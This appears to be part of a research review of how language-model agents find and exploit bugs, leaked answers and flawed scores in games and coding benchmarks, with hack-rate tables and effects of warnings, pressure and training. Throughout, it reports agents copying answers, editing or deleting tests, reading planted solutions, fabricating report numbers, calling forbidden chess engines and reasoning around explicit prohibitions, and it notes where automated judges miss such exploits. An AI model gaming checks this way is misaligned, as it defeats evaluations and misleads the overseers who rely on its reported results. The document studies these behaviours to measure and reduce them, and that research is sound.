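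Human reviewers can recognize an exploit nobody anticipated, as they did in StarCraft, but they often see only a selection of the evidence. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems and many of the tests for their solutions. The agents could copy the expected answers or edit the tests. The researchers used automated checks to find suspicious cases, reviewed 27 problems by hand, and spot-checked some of the rest. They could therefore have missed an exploit that the automated checks didn't flag.

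One of those checks recorded any change to the test files. It caught six cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the testing script, although its solutions were correct. Gabor and colleagues think the model had learned to clean up test files after finishing its work. The check detected the deletions, but a person had to recognize that they had not helped the model pass.

They also kept some tests hidden from the agents, expecting copied answers to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. But some honest solutions failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, and three of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions passed every test even though they used shortcuts that would not work in general.

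A language model can also read an agent's work and judge whether it contains an exploit. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 caught every known exploit on problems with clear requirements and raised one false alarm. Only 12 of the 308 submissions were known to contain exploits, so this result is very uncertain. GPT-5 made four errors on a much smaller group of problems with unclear requirements, though Gabor and colleagues consider most of those judgments debatable.

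Judges did much worse on exploits designed to be subtle. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had a model generate realistic records of coding sessions for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, and three software engineers reviewed them. Of the 517 records kept, 268 contained exploits. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read each record separately and 63% when it could compare several.

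The score is macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each of the two possible answers, then averages the two results. Random guessing on an evenly split set would score about 50%. The generated records may be harder to classify than typical ones because the instructions were to write exploits that were hard to notice and honest work that looked like exploitation.

Even the engineers did not always agree. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

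*κ* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The engineers' kappa for whether a record contained an exploit was 0.776, which is good, though they still disagreed on some cases.

Some exploits are not a single action that code can record. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build statistical models from data containing planted shortcuts. In one task, the public test data included near copies of the training data, so an agent could look up the answers instead of predicting them. Examining the data was a normal part of the work, so the researchers used two language models to judge whether the submitted model relied on those copies.

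The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. Their agreement was weaker, with a kappa of 0.52, on a task where the labels were random and no honest method could predict them. One judge found exploitation in 11.7% of those runs and the other in 21.0%. These figures imply that they agreed on about 87% of the runs, but two judges who found exploitation at those rates would agree on about 72% by chance.

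Under this task's instructions, reading the test labels counted as reward hacking only if the agent's final solution depended on them. Code could easily detect when an agent read the labels, but it would then flag many runs that the researchers did not consider exploits.

Prasad and colleagues also asked a third model, GLM-5.2, to judge all 1,258 runs. It found exploitation in 59.5% of them, close to the original judges' average of 57.1%. This makes it less likely that the result comes from a judge favoring its own company's models, though all three judges could still be making the same mistake.

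Researchers could combine these methods in Hack-Verifiable TextArena by selecting games with the detector and then reading the agent's reasoning to separate mistakes from deliberate use of the bug. They could also read a sample of the other wins to look for flaws that nobody had planted. Bercovich and colleagues found that a model judge detected exploits less well without access to the agent's reasoning.

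## How language-model agents find flaws

An agent has to find a flaw before it can choose whether to use it, but the detector in a hack-verifiable game records only the use. Leaving accidents aside, the chance that an agent exploits a bug is:

*P*(use) = *P*(find) × *P*(use | find)

The last term is the chance that the agent uses a bug it has found. Suppose one agent finds the bug in 80% of its trajectories and uses it in a quarter of those, while another finds it in 20% and always uses it. Both exploit the bug in 20% of their trajectories, although the first finds it four times as often and usually leaves it alone.

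In one trace that Roth and colleagues published, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a bug in the altered Wordle and declined to use it. The model had worked out that the program pads short guesses with letters from the secret word, but decided that the exploit was "off the table" because it broke the rules. It had one guess left and nine candidate words. A detector would have recorded nothing for the padding bug, just as if the model had never noticed it. Refusing may not have hurt the model's chances much, since letters revealed by a last guess usually come too late to help. After refusing, the model looked for where the program stored the secret word.

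An agent can find a flaw by reading the source code, noticing a strange response from the game, or comparing the results of many attempts. To study how agents find flaws separately from how they use them, researchers can read an agent's reasoning or ask it to report the flaws it sees.

### Reading the source code

The Wordle game with only two guesses, described at the start of this report, is the clearest published example. The model began by reading the rules and the source code "to understand what I'm working with". It displayed env.py, which contains the game's code, and noted that it had two attempts, that the secret word was a common noun from a basic English word list, and that the program padded short guesses.

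The instructions already gave the number of attempts. The word list narrowed the possibilities, but the model would still have had to find the word. The padding was the bug. After opening the file, the model saw at once how to use it and described the exploit without making a guess.

The model then found the answer in another file, so it never tried a short guess. The trace is good evidence that the model could find the logical bug, but it does not show the model using the bug.

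The exposed file made the bug much easier to find. Reading it used no turns, because file commands do not count, while trying a short guess would have used up half the model's attempts. The model could also find the bug by comparing a short program with the rules of a famous game, whereas a player without the code would need some reason to submit a guess that the instructions forbid, and would then have to work out why the feedback looked odd.

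In another trace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finds the same bug in the source code, so the discovery was not a one-time accident. But we can't calculate a discovery rate, because Roth and colleagues selected which traces to publish, and their results count exploits rather than how often an agent opened env.py or understood the flaw in it.

Reading code can also uncover bugs that nobody planted. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, a first-hand account from August 2026, Thacker describes asking an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue, to look for bugs in NetHack, the dungeon game in which an earlier agent had "found" the Oracle by hallucinating. Thacker wanted help with white-box work, which is security researchers' term for searching for flaws with access to the source code.

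Within a few hours, the model found a way to crash the game at any moment. A player who timed the crash correctly could make the game duplicate an item when it recovered. Thacker reproduced this on the main public server and used the extra items to reach the top of its leaderboard for NetHack 5.0, with 29,926,212 points. Other players noticed the strange activity and alerted the developers, who fixed the bug and then blocked a way around their first fix.

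The developers' repairs are strong evidence that the bug was real. The account shows less about what an agent would do if asked only to play, because Thacker told the model to hunt for bugs and then decided to exploit what it found. The account also covers a single success, and people rarely write about searches that find nothing.

### Noticing odd behavior during play

*GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, April 2026) measures how many bugs agents find when asked to look for them. The benchmark has 124 known bugs across 30 games, which include action, adventure, role-playing, strategy, simulation and puzzle games.

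Separate AI agents for design, programming and art built the games together. Another agent then tested each game. If it found too few bugs, the system added features to make the game more complex and tested it again. Three professional testers reviewed 378 candidate bugs and confirmed 124. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.901).

Each agent had instructions to act as a quality-assurance expert and expose bugs rather than finish the game quickly. At every step, the agent chose an action and compared the result with what it expected. When the two differed, it tried to reproduce the problem before reporting it. It also kept summaries of what it had tested so that it could continue over long sessions and after restarting a game.

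A separate language model, GPT-5.2, compared the reports with the known bugs. The score was recall:

recall = known bugs the agent reported / all known bugs

This measure does not penalize false alarms. Jiang and colleagues reason that a missed bug is worse for a developer than a false report.

The agents could only play the game in one setting, but in the other they also had its source code and the documents describing how it should work. The table gives the results after 500 steps for six of the 22 model versions.

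| Model | Bugs found from play alone | Bugs found with code and documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 44 (35.5%) | 60 (48.4%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 38 (30.6%) | 51 (41.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34 (27.4%) | 47 (37.9%) |
| OpenAI o3 | 31 (25.0%) | 43 (34.7%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29 (23.4%) | 41 (33.1%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 18 (14.5%) | 28 (22.6%) |

Every model found more bugs when given the code and documents. With them, Claude Opus 4.6 found 43 bugs in 100 steps, almost as many as in 500 steps of play alone. Because the agents received both together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the code.

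Extended reasoning also made a large difference. Given code and documents, Qwen3-32B found 42 bugs with extended reasoning and 19 without it. This comparison is more useful than one between different companies' models, because GPT-5.2, for example, appears only among the models without extended reasoning.

Even the best agent missed 64 of the 124 bugs. Jiang and colleagues divided the bugs into three levels of difficulty according to how hard they are to discover:

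- **Easy** bugs are visible in a single observation.
- **Medium** bugs require the agent to reason about a rule over a short series of actions.
- **Hard** bugs appear only when the agent connects events that are far apart.

In a further experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent found most of the easy bugs within 300 steps but only about 30% of the medium ones within 500. Hard bugs took longest, and the agent was still finding more of them when it ran out of steps. Jiang and colleagues attribute the misses to reasoning errors that build up over long sessions, difficulty tracking the game's state, and a lack of systematic testing. Without the memory summaries, the agent kept returning to situations it had already tested.

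One of the games, CASTLE, shows what these bugs are like. It is a text adventure with eight rooms, in which the player must collect three fragments of a key and combine them to escape. It has three known bugs:

- The player can make the complete key from any two fragments.
- The description of the bedroom mentions a small key before the player has opened the drawer that hides it.
- An item that the player drops doesn't appear in the description of the room.

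The first bug lets the player skip part of the game by making an illegal move. The second leaks hidden state. The third is an error but doesn't help the player win. Because recall counts all three equally, a model's score on this benchmark doesn't measure the share of useful exploits it can find.

In a case study with CASTLE, Claude Opus 4.6 tested the game in sessions of up to 300 steps, and a coding agent fixed the bugs it reported. Claude found the bedroom description and the missing dropped item in the first session. It found the two-fragment key, the most useful of the three to a player, only in the second. Jiang and colleagues had labeled this bug easy, although a tester has to collect two fragments before seeing it.

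The scores probably overstate the share of these games' bugs that an agent would find. Jiang and colleagues describe the bugs as injected, but the candidates came from an AI testing agent's earlier reports, so any bug that agent missed could not enter the list. However, Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and newer models may find more.

Agents have also found unplanted bugs in commercial games. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, a testing agent for large online role-playing games. TITAN completed 95% of 20 tasks in two games and detected 15 bugs. The best results from other automated methods were 82% and nine bugs. Four of the bugs TITAN detected during the study were previously unknown.

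TITAN receives a simplified description of the game in which, for example, a character's exact health is reduced to high, medium or low. The simplification makes long tasks manageable for a language model, but an agent with only that description would not notice if a potion restored slightly too much health.

*VideoGameQA Bench* (Taesiri, 2025) tests whether models can spot glitches in existing images and videos. An agent that plays the game must first reach the right place and perform the right action to make a glitch appear.

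GBQA and TITAN both used agents instructed to test the game. An agent that is trying to win has less reason to examine a strange response, especially if doing so uses up a turn. The closest example from the altered TextArena games is a single 15-puzzle trace in which a model recalled that the program had accepted an illegal swap, and the source code was available there too.

### Searching over many attempts

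Speedrunners try to finish a game as quickly as possible and may practice the same game for years, which can expose flaws that ordinary players miss. In *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (2026), Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues mention a glitch that a speedrunner found in Super Mario Bros. 40 years after its release. Their benchmark tests whether language-model agents can improve their times in ten games, including platform, racing, role-playing and strategy games.

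In the online setting, an agent looks at the current screen and chooses the next action or a short series of actions. In the offline setting, it writes a complete list of controller inputs without seeing the screen, and a program replays the list from the beginning. The agent then learns on which frame it reached the goal, or that it failed. It edits the list and tries again, for 200 turns in most experiments, and keeps the fastest version.

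This procedure could find a bug much as the evolved Q*bert agent did. The games are deterministic, so the agent could repeat any time-saving glitch that an edit happened to trigger.

In the online test on Pokémon Blue, Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames to earn the first badge, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames. At 60 frames per second, that is about 11 minutes, compared with about 44 for Claude Opus 5. Glitches do not explain the gap, because the record comes from a speedrun category that forbids them; the human took a better route and played it better.

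Other agents tried offline to improve the run by Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3 did best, cutting the time by 24.4%. Much of the reduction came from avoiding a defeat at the gym that had delayed the original run.

The first level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, shows how a starting point can limit a search. Eleven agents began with a working run of 9,498 frames, and the best improved it to 8,412. Eight of them also finished the level without a starting run, in 1,844 to 2,405 frames, so even the slowest run built from scratch was more than three times as fast as the best edited one. The other three never reached the goal without a starting run.

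Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that an agent with a working run tends to make small changes to it and keep its route. Many exploits require an action that at first looks pointless or harmful, and such an agent is unlikely to try one.

Agents did better with more attempts. When they could test up to 200 versions in each turn, GLM 5.2 came close to the human record on the first level of Super Mario Land. In SuperTux, one large improvement came from reducing deaths in the run from 13 to 2.

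A run that was already very good left much less room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol cut three frames, or a twentieth of a second, from an 18,834-frame run of Super Mario Bros. Combining two near-optimal runs produced one that was 26 frames shorter than the faster of the two. The three-frame saving is not a new record, because the 18,834-frame run dates from 2003 and speedrunners have since beaten it.

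Fujinuma and colleagues report no case of a model finding or using a glitch. The improvements they explain came mainly from avoiding mistakes and choosing better routes. But the benchmark's score is a frame count, which does not distinguish a clever jump from a passage through a solid wall. To tell them apart, someone would have to replay the fastest runs and look for behavior the game's designers did not intend. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about whether repeated search leads language models to bugs.

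A famous game would be a poor place to test whether agents can discover flaws, because a model may have read about the game's glitches during training and might simply remember them. Fujinuma and colleagues compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a less familiar open-source game of the same kind. The best improvement was 24.4% in Pokémon but only 5.9% in Tuxemon, where four of the eleven agents never reached the first gym. The games may also differ in difficulty, but the result is consistent with models benefiting from what they have read about popular games.

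### Unplanted bugs in ordinary play

Agents sometimes run into real bugs without being asked to look for them, but few cases are documented. The best one comes from *CausalGame*, the causal reasoning test whose interface accidentally exposed the name of the scenario. The agents had access to a command line, and DeepSeek V4 Pro often used it to examine the simulator's interface instead of studying the causes at work in the game. In one session it read a name containing "env_shift" and concluded that the environment would change between the first and second stages. That change was the trap the researchers had set, and the agent had identified it without collecting any data.

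The agent found this leak by inspecting the software around the game, which is more like reading source code than noticing a strange move. The leaked name was also useful to the agent. One model, GLM-5.1, had a survival rate of 94% in trials with the name and 66% in trials without it.

A bug can also get in an agent's way. In Pokémon, the player needs an item called the Lift Key, which a member of the criminal gang Team Rocket drops. Because of a bug, which the game's developers fixed in the later version Yellow, the player has to speak to him twice to get it. Joel Zhang, who developed a project in which Google's Gemini played the game, told the model about this, according to the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). The case is therefore not evidence that Gemini could find the solution itself.

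Fujinuma and colleagues recount that Gemini also expected to need tea at a point where its version of Pokémon required soda, because it had confused two versions of the game. A model that relies on memories of another version could mistake correct behavior for a bug, or assume that a glitch from that version exists in the one it is playing.

Some reported cheating in games relies on shortcuts that don't involve a flaw in the game. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describe an incident in a tournament for StarCraft programs, where GPT-6 Astra reportedly downloaded and ran a leading human-written bot.

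An agent can finish a long game without finding a glitch. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* describes a run of about 3,300 tool calls through a three-dimensional puzzle game. It treats the run as spatial problem-solving and mentions no glitches. The model's task was to finish the game, so the run is weak evidence about its ability to find glitches.

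The evidence is strongest for agents finding bugs by reading source code. Models have found planted bugs this way in small games and a previously unknown one in NetHack, and agents in GBQA did better when they had the code and design documents. There is also good evidence that agents asked to test a game can notice bugs by playing it, although they miss many. Much less is known about agents that are only trying to win, and there is almost no evidence that repeated attempts lead language models to glitches. Researchers could test this by removing env.py from the altered TextArena games and letting agents play many times. Any bug they then described would have to come from play or from a guess about how the program works.

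## How often agents use the flaws, and what changes the rate

In the altered TextArena games, the 12 models that Roth and colleagues compared exploited a logical bug in 34.8% of their trajectories on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 8%, and Qwen3.6-Plus the highest, 50%.

The design called for five three-game trajectories in each of the five games with a bug, so 25 per model.

| Model | Hack rate, logical bugs | Approximate 95% interval |
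|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50% | 30–70% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 44% | 27–63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40% | 23–59% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 40% | 23–59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 23–59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 20–55% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 20–55% |
| o3 | 35% | 18–57% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32% | 17–52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 14–48% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28% | 14–48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 2–25% |

Roth and colleagues published the rates without intervals. The intervals here were calculated with Wilson's method, which is standard for proportions from small samples, on the assumption that the trajectories are independent. The assumed number of trajectories is 25 for most models but 20 for o3 and Qwen3.6-Plus. A rate based on 25 trajectories must be a multiple of 4%, so the rates of 35% and 50% probably come from fewer. Both are possible with 20 trajectories, which is how many a model would have if it had no results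 for one of the five games. In that case, its average would also cover a different mix of bugs.

A trajectory rate doesn't show how often an agent used the bug within the three games. If every hacked trajectory contained exactly one hacked game, agents exploited a bug in 11.6% of games. If they exploited it in all three, the figure is 34.8%. An agent with a constant 13.3% chance of using the bug in each game would also reach the average trajectory rate:

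1 − (1 − 0.133)³ ≈ 0.348

The experiments on difficulty and instructions used single games, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

### Most of the ranking is not secure

For a true rate *p* and *n* independent trajectories, the standard error is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.35 × 0.65/25) ≈ 0.095

A model whose true rate is 35% could therefore easily score 25% or 45%. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 13.5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation only if they differed by roughly 26 points or more. The largest gap in the table, excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, is 22 points.

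The rates of the other 11 models have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, less than the nearly 10 points that chance would typically produce if all 11 had the same true rate. These rates are therefore not good evidence that GPT-5.4, for example, exploits bugs less often than Kimi K2.5.

Gemini 3.1 Pro probably does exploit bugs less often than the others. If its true rate were 37%, the average of the others, it would have only about a one in a thousand chance of exploiting a bug in two or fewer of 25 independent trajectories. Because we picked out the lowest of 12 results, the chance of seeing one this low is higher than that, but still small.

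The low rate could mean that Gemini rarely finds the bugs or that it finds them but doesn't use them. The published reasoning traces don't settle this. In one, described earlier, the model rejects the short-guess exploit in Wordle because it breaks the rules. In another, it calls the same padding "a critical flaw" and decides to use it.

Treating the trajectories as independent also ignores differences between the games. Roth and colleagues report that hack rates vary widely across environments with the same type of exploit. Suppose a model always exploits the bugs in two of five games and never exploits those in the other three. Repeating the test on the same games would give a rate of 40% every time. But as an estimate of how often the model would exploit other bugs, that rate is effectively based on five observations, so its standard error is about 24 percentage points.

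The column is therefore reasonable evidence that many models exploit these five bugs fairly often, but it doesn't reliably show which models do so most. Some recorded uses may also be accidental illegal moves.

*CausalGame* leaked the scenario name by accident, and models repeated it in 20% to 62% of trials. Stronger models generally repeated it more often. Repetition is a less direct measure than a detector, because an agent could use the name without repeating it or repeat it without relying on it. *CausalGame* attributes most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's unfinished runs to the model probing the interface for shortcuts, and leaves these runs out of the survival averages.

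### Newer models

Most models on the leaderboard now have successors. Tests of these newer models have mainly used planted or leaked answers, so they don't give updated rates for bugs in game code. They show how much the rate of exploitation can vary between models and from one release to the next.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test to a game bug. Agents played chess or Go against another model, starting from a favorable position. The opponent's configuration file revealed the address of a game engine, a program that calculates strong moves. *CheatBench* counted an agent as cheating if it tried to call the engine.

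Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so, and Claude Fable 5.1 did in 2% of its runs. The rate was 25% for GPT-6 Astra, 34% for Kimi K3, 50% for Muse Spark 1.3, 82% for GPT-6 Sol, 93% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 100% for Grok 4.7. Chance could explain most of the TextArena ranking, but these differences are far too large for that.

A low rate in one setting may not carry over to another. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not tamper with the game engine but cheated in every run in five of the benchmark's other nine categories, including creative writing and timed arithmetic. The harness also affects the rate. When Phan and colleagues replaced OpenAI's own harness with a general-purpose one, GPT-6 Astra's rate in board games rose from 25% to 57.5%. The same change raised Muse Spark 1.3's rate from 50% to 94% but lowered Kimi K3's from 30.6% to 13.9%.

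Rates can also change quickly between releases. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined how agents had passed tasks in software benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real code, a common exploit was to find the official solution in the project's version history. The table gives the share of passed tasks in which the researchers confirmed an exploit.

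| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

This measure covers only passed tasks, so if a model stops exploiting a task and then fails it, that task is no longer counted. For Anthropic's models, Luo and colleagues found that Fable 5 had a rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so most of the drop between the two models is not due to the change in tasks. The models also ran under different conditions, including different access to the network and version history, which could explain some of the differences.

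CheatBench supports the low recent figures for software. In its software category, Fable 5.1 cheated on 10% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra on none. But GPT-6 Astra tried to call the engine in a quarter of its board games, so its software result doesn't show that it avoids exploits in general.

Phan and colleagues also compared current models with two older ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four non-game tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues (a lower *P*(find)) and were less likely to act on those they found (a lower *P*(use | find)). A rise in exploitation between generations can therefore reflect a greater willingness to use flaws as well as a greater ability to find them.

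### Harder games

Roth and colleagues tested whether agents exploit flaws more often when a game is harder to win honestly. They used Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty, and tested five of the 12 models: Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5-Codex. They did ten single-game runs for each combination of model, game and level, or 750 runs in total.

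The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Ten runs give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so a difference between two neighboring levels for one model is weak evidence. A steady rise across all five levels is stronger evidence, because five unrelated results with no ties would fall in increasing order by chance only once in 120 times.

These rates include every run in which the agent either used a logical bug or opened a file containing the answer. A rise with difficulty could therefore come entirely from agents opening the file. The researchers' software has separate switches for the two, so it would be easy to rerun the experiment with only the bug.

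Even then, the Tower of Hanoi results would be hard to interpret, because adding disks also increases the number of moves the bug saves and the chance of an accidental illegal move. Shuffling the 15-puzzle more has similar effects.

Wordle is a somewhat better test. Cutting the guesses from six to two makes an honest win less likely but doesn't change how many letters a short guess exposes. It also leaves fewer opportunities for accidents, so accidents are a poor explanation for a rise in the hack rate. However, each short guess uses a larger share of the attempts, from one-sixth in the easiest version to half in the hardest.

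*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) came closer to separating the difficulty of honest work from the value of a shortcut. Its agents processed data, searched logs, sped up programs and reconstructed damaged datasets. The harder versions of these tasks had more data, more irrelevant files, and tighter limits on time and memory, but offered the same opportunities for exploits. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls in the harder versions and 12 in the standard ones.

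All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 0.9% to 4.1% for GPT-4o, and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could easily be chance, but all 13 rates are very unlikely to have risen by chance alone. This is good evidence that models can exploit flaws more often because a task is harder, although a shortcut also becomes more valuable when it replaces more work.

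Thaman made exploits harder by hiding unnecessary files, protecting the grading code, varying the intermediate outputs and checking each step. Together these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

In their later test on terminal tasks, Roth and colleagues also found more exploitation on harder tasks, measuring difficulty by how long models took to solve a task honestly. Longer tasks give agents more time to come across the planted files, but the extra time at the end of a long task probably explains only part of the increase, because half of the first exploits came in the first quarter of a run.

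### Instructions not to exploit flaws

For their experiment on instructions, Roth and colleagues used the same five models and three games, again with both the bug and the answer file available. They compared three kinds of prompt:

- **Regular:** the agent should try to win.
- **Strict:** the agent should try to win and must follow the rules.
- **Hacking forbidden:** the agent must also avoid hacks and unintended behavior. One version of this prompt said "do not exploit bugs, shortcuts, or any unintended behaviors".

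Each kind of prompt had three wordings, and the researchers chose one at random for each run, which reduces the risk that a result depends on a single phrase. Every model played ten games per environment under each kind of prompt, for a total of 30 games per kind.

The hack rate fell with each step from regular to forbidden in all five models but never reached zero. The remaining cases could include deliberate disobedience and accidental illegal moves. Some agents may also have thought that reading a file was allowed.

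The strict prompt should in principle affect use of the bugs more than use of the answer file. Exploiting the bug in any of these three games breaks a written rule, such as the ban on placing a larger disk on a smaller one, but the rules don't mention other files. The published rates combine the two routes, so we can't tell whether agents responded to this difference.

The terminal-task study shows in more detail how a warning's wording matters. Roth and colleagues kept the planted solutions and tests in a folder named admin and gave five newer or comparable agents increasingly specific warnings. Each percentage in the table comes from 85 to 89 completed runs.

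| Warning | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| There may be a vulnerability; avoid it | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| There may be an information leak; avoid it | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the contents of admin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

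For four of the agents, a vague warning roughly halved the rate of exploitation, and a more specific one nearly eliminated it. The vague warning is the most realistic of these conditions, since a designer who knew exactly where a flaw was could usually fix it. The nearly perfect results at the bottom of the table are therefore of limited use against accidental bugs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's exploit rate was 12 points higher with the vague warning than with none. The difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it could be chance, but the warning clearly didn't produce the large drop found in the other models. In one trace, the model's reasoning went from questioning whether running the reference solution was an unintended exploit to justifying it as valid problem-solving.

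Specific prohibitions can also leave loopholes. After being told not to read the contents of admin, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could still run the programs inside. With a logical bug, an agent told not to make illegal moves in Tower of Hanoi might similarly decide that any move the program accepts is legal.

Other studies find that instructions can reduce cheating. On software benchmarks, *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) reports that prompts calling for principled behavior cut exploit attempts to single-digit percentages. Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work. These reminders often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

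A prompt can change the rate of cheating without mentioning cheating. An earlier chess test had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to show their chess ability against other players. The original wording could make a chess engine seem like a reasonable tool, so some of the difference may come from how agents understood the task.

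### Pressure to win

Roth and colleagues also tested whether agents exploit flaws more often when losing seems to have worse consequences. They again used five models, three games and ten runs per combination, with both routes available. The low-pressure prompt contained only a request to win. The high-pressure prompt included promises of rewards for winning and threats of punishment for losing or making mistakes. The most extreme prompt also included statements that the agent's existence depended on winning and that another model would replace it if it failed or played too slowly.

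These threats had little effect on hack rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less often under greater pressure, which Roth and colleagues consider surprising and leave for further study. The experiment ran 30 games per model at each pressure level, so it could have missed a modest increase or decrease.

The prompts also changed more than the amount of pressure. They included an instruction to win in as few turns as possible, which makes the bug in Tower of Hanoi more attractive, and a threat to punish mistakes, which could make an agent more careful about illegal moves. These effects might partly cancel out. A cleaner experiment would change only the consequences of losing.

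### Training

Training can reinforce an exploit, as it did in Q*bert. It is harder to tell whether training also makes a language model more likely to exploit flaws in tasks it wasn't trained on, because developers change many things between one model and the next.

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training on text. After that initial training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

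| Type of task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log searches | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up programs | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstructing datasets | 0.5% | 13.5% |

The difference is large and appears in every type of task, but Thaman describes the comparison as observational. The two models differ in everything that followed their initial training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to high exploit rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training combined it with other methods, had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks.

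These tasks differ from games with logical bugs. Agents worked with files and programs instead of making moves under a game's rules, and Thaman counted reading leaked information and altering the grading code as exploits. Some cases resemble a faulty win check. In one, R1-Zero was supposed to train a statistical model. It read the checking program, which only required a model file and a report containing three numbers, so it submitted an empty file and made up the numbers.

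In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models directly on flawed games, so they could compare the same models before and after training. They used text versions of small grid games from earlier AI safety research. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns points by entering arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also collect these points without completing a lap by stepping back and forth over one tile. They recorded both the visible score and a hidden score for doing what the designers wanted.

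Researchers trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each starting position, the training method sampled a group of games, compared their total scores, and made the choices in the better games more likely. After training, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible score of about 22 in Boat Race but a hidden score near 0. An agent that completed laps could have reached a hidden score of about 50. Before training, the models' visible and hidden scores were both close to the minimum, with no comparable gap between them.

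Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration. The models found the back-and-forth trick almost immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had no successful laps to reinforce. In a similar game, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit, and giving the agent a longer record of its own moves didn't prevent it.

Some models exploited the flaw in Boat Race without any training on it. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out that it should go around the track and completed laps. The prompts didn't state the goal, so an agent could use the trick without knowingly breaking a rule. When told to complete laps, Qwen3-235B-Instruct raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, which suggests that it had failed partly because it didn't know the task.

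The flaw in Boat Race is in the reward rather than the code, because the program awards points exactly as its designers specified. The agents had no source code to inspect. The study is strong evidence that a language model can learn to exploit a flawed score by training on it, but it doesn't show that the model would then look for bugs in other games.

o3's results are another reason not to apply Thaman's ranking to game bugs. It had the second-highest exploit rate of Thaman's 13 models, but its 35% on the TextArena bugs was almost exactly average. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on ordinary games and another on games with exploitable bugs, then compare their hack rates on altered games that neither had seen.

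## Using a flaw compared with using a planted answer

Roth and colleagues planted both the bugs and the answer files in the altered TextArena games. An agent has to understand a bug to use it deliberately, whereas it only has to read an answer.

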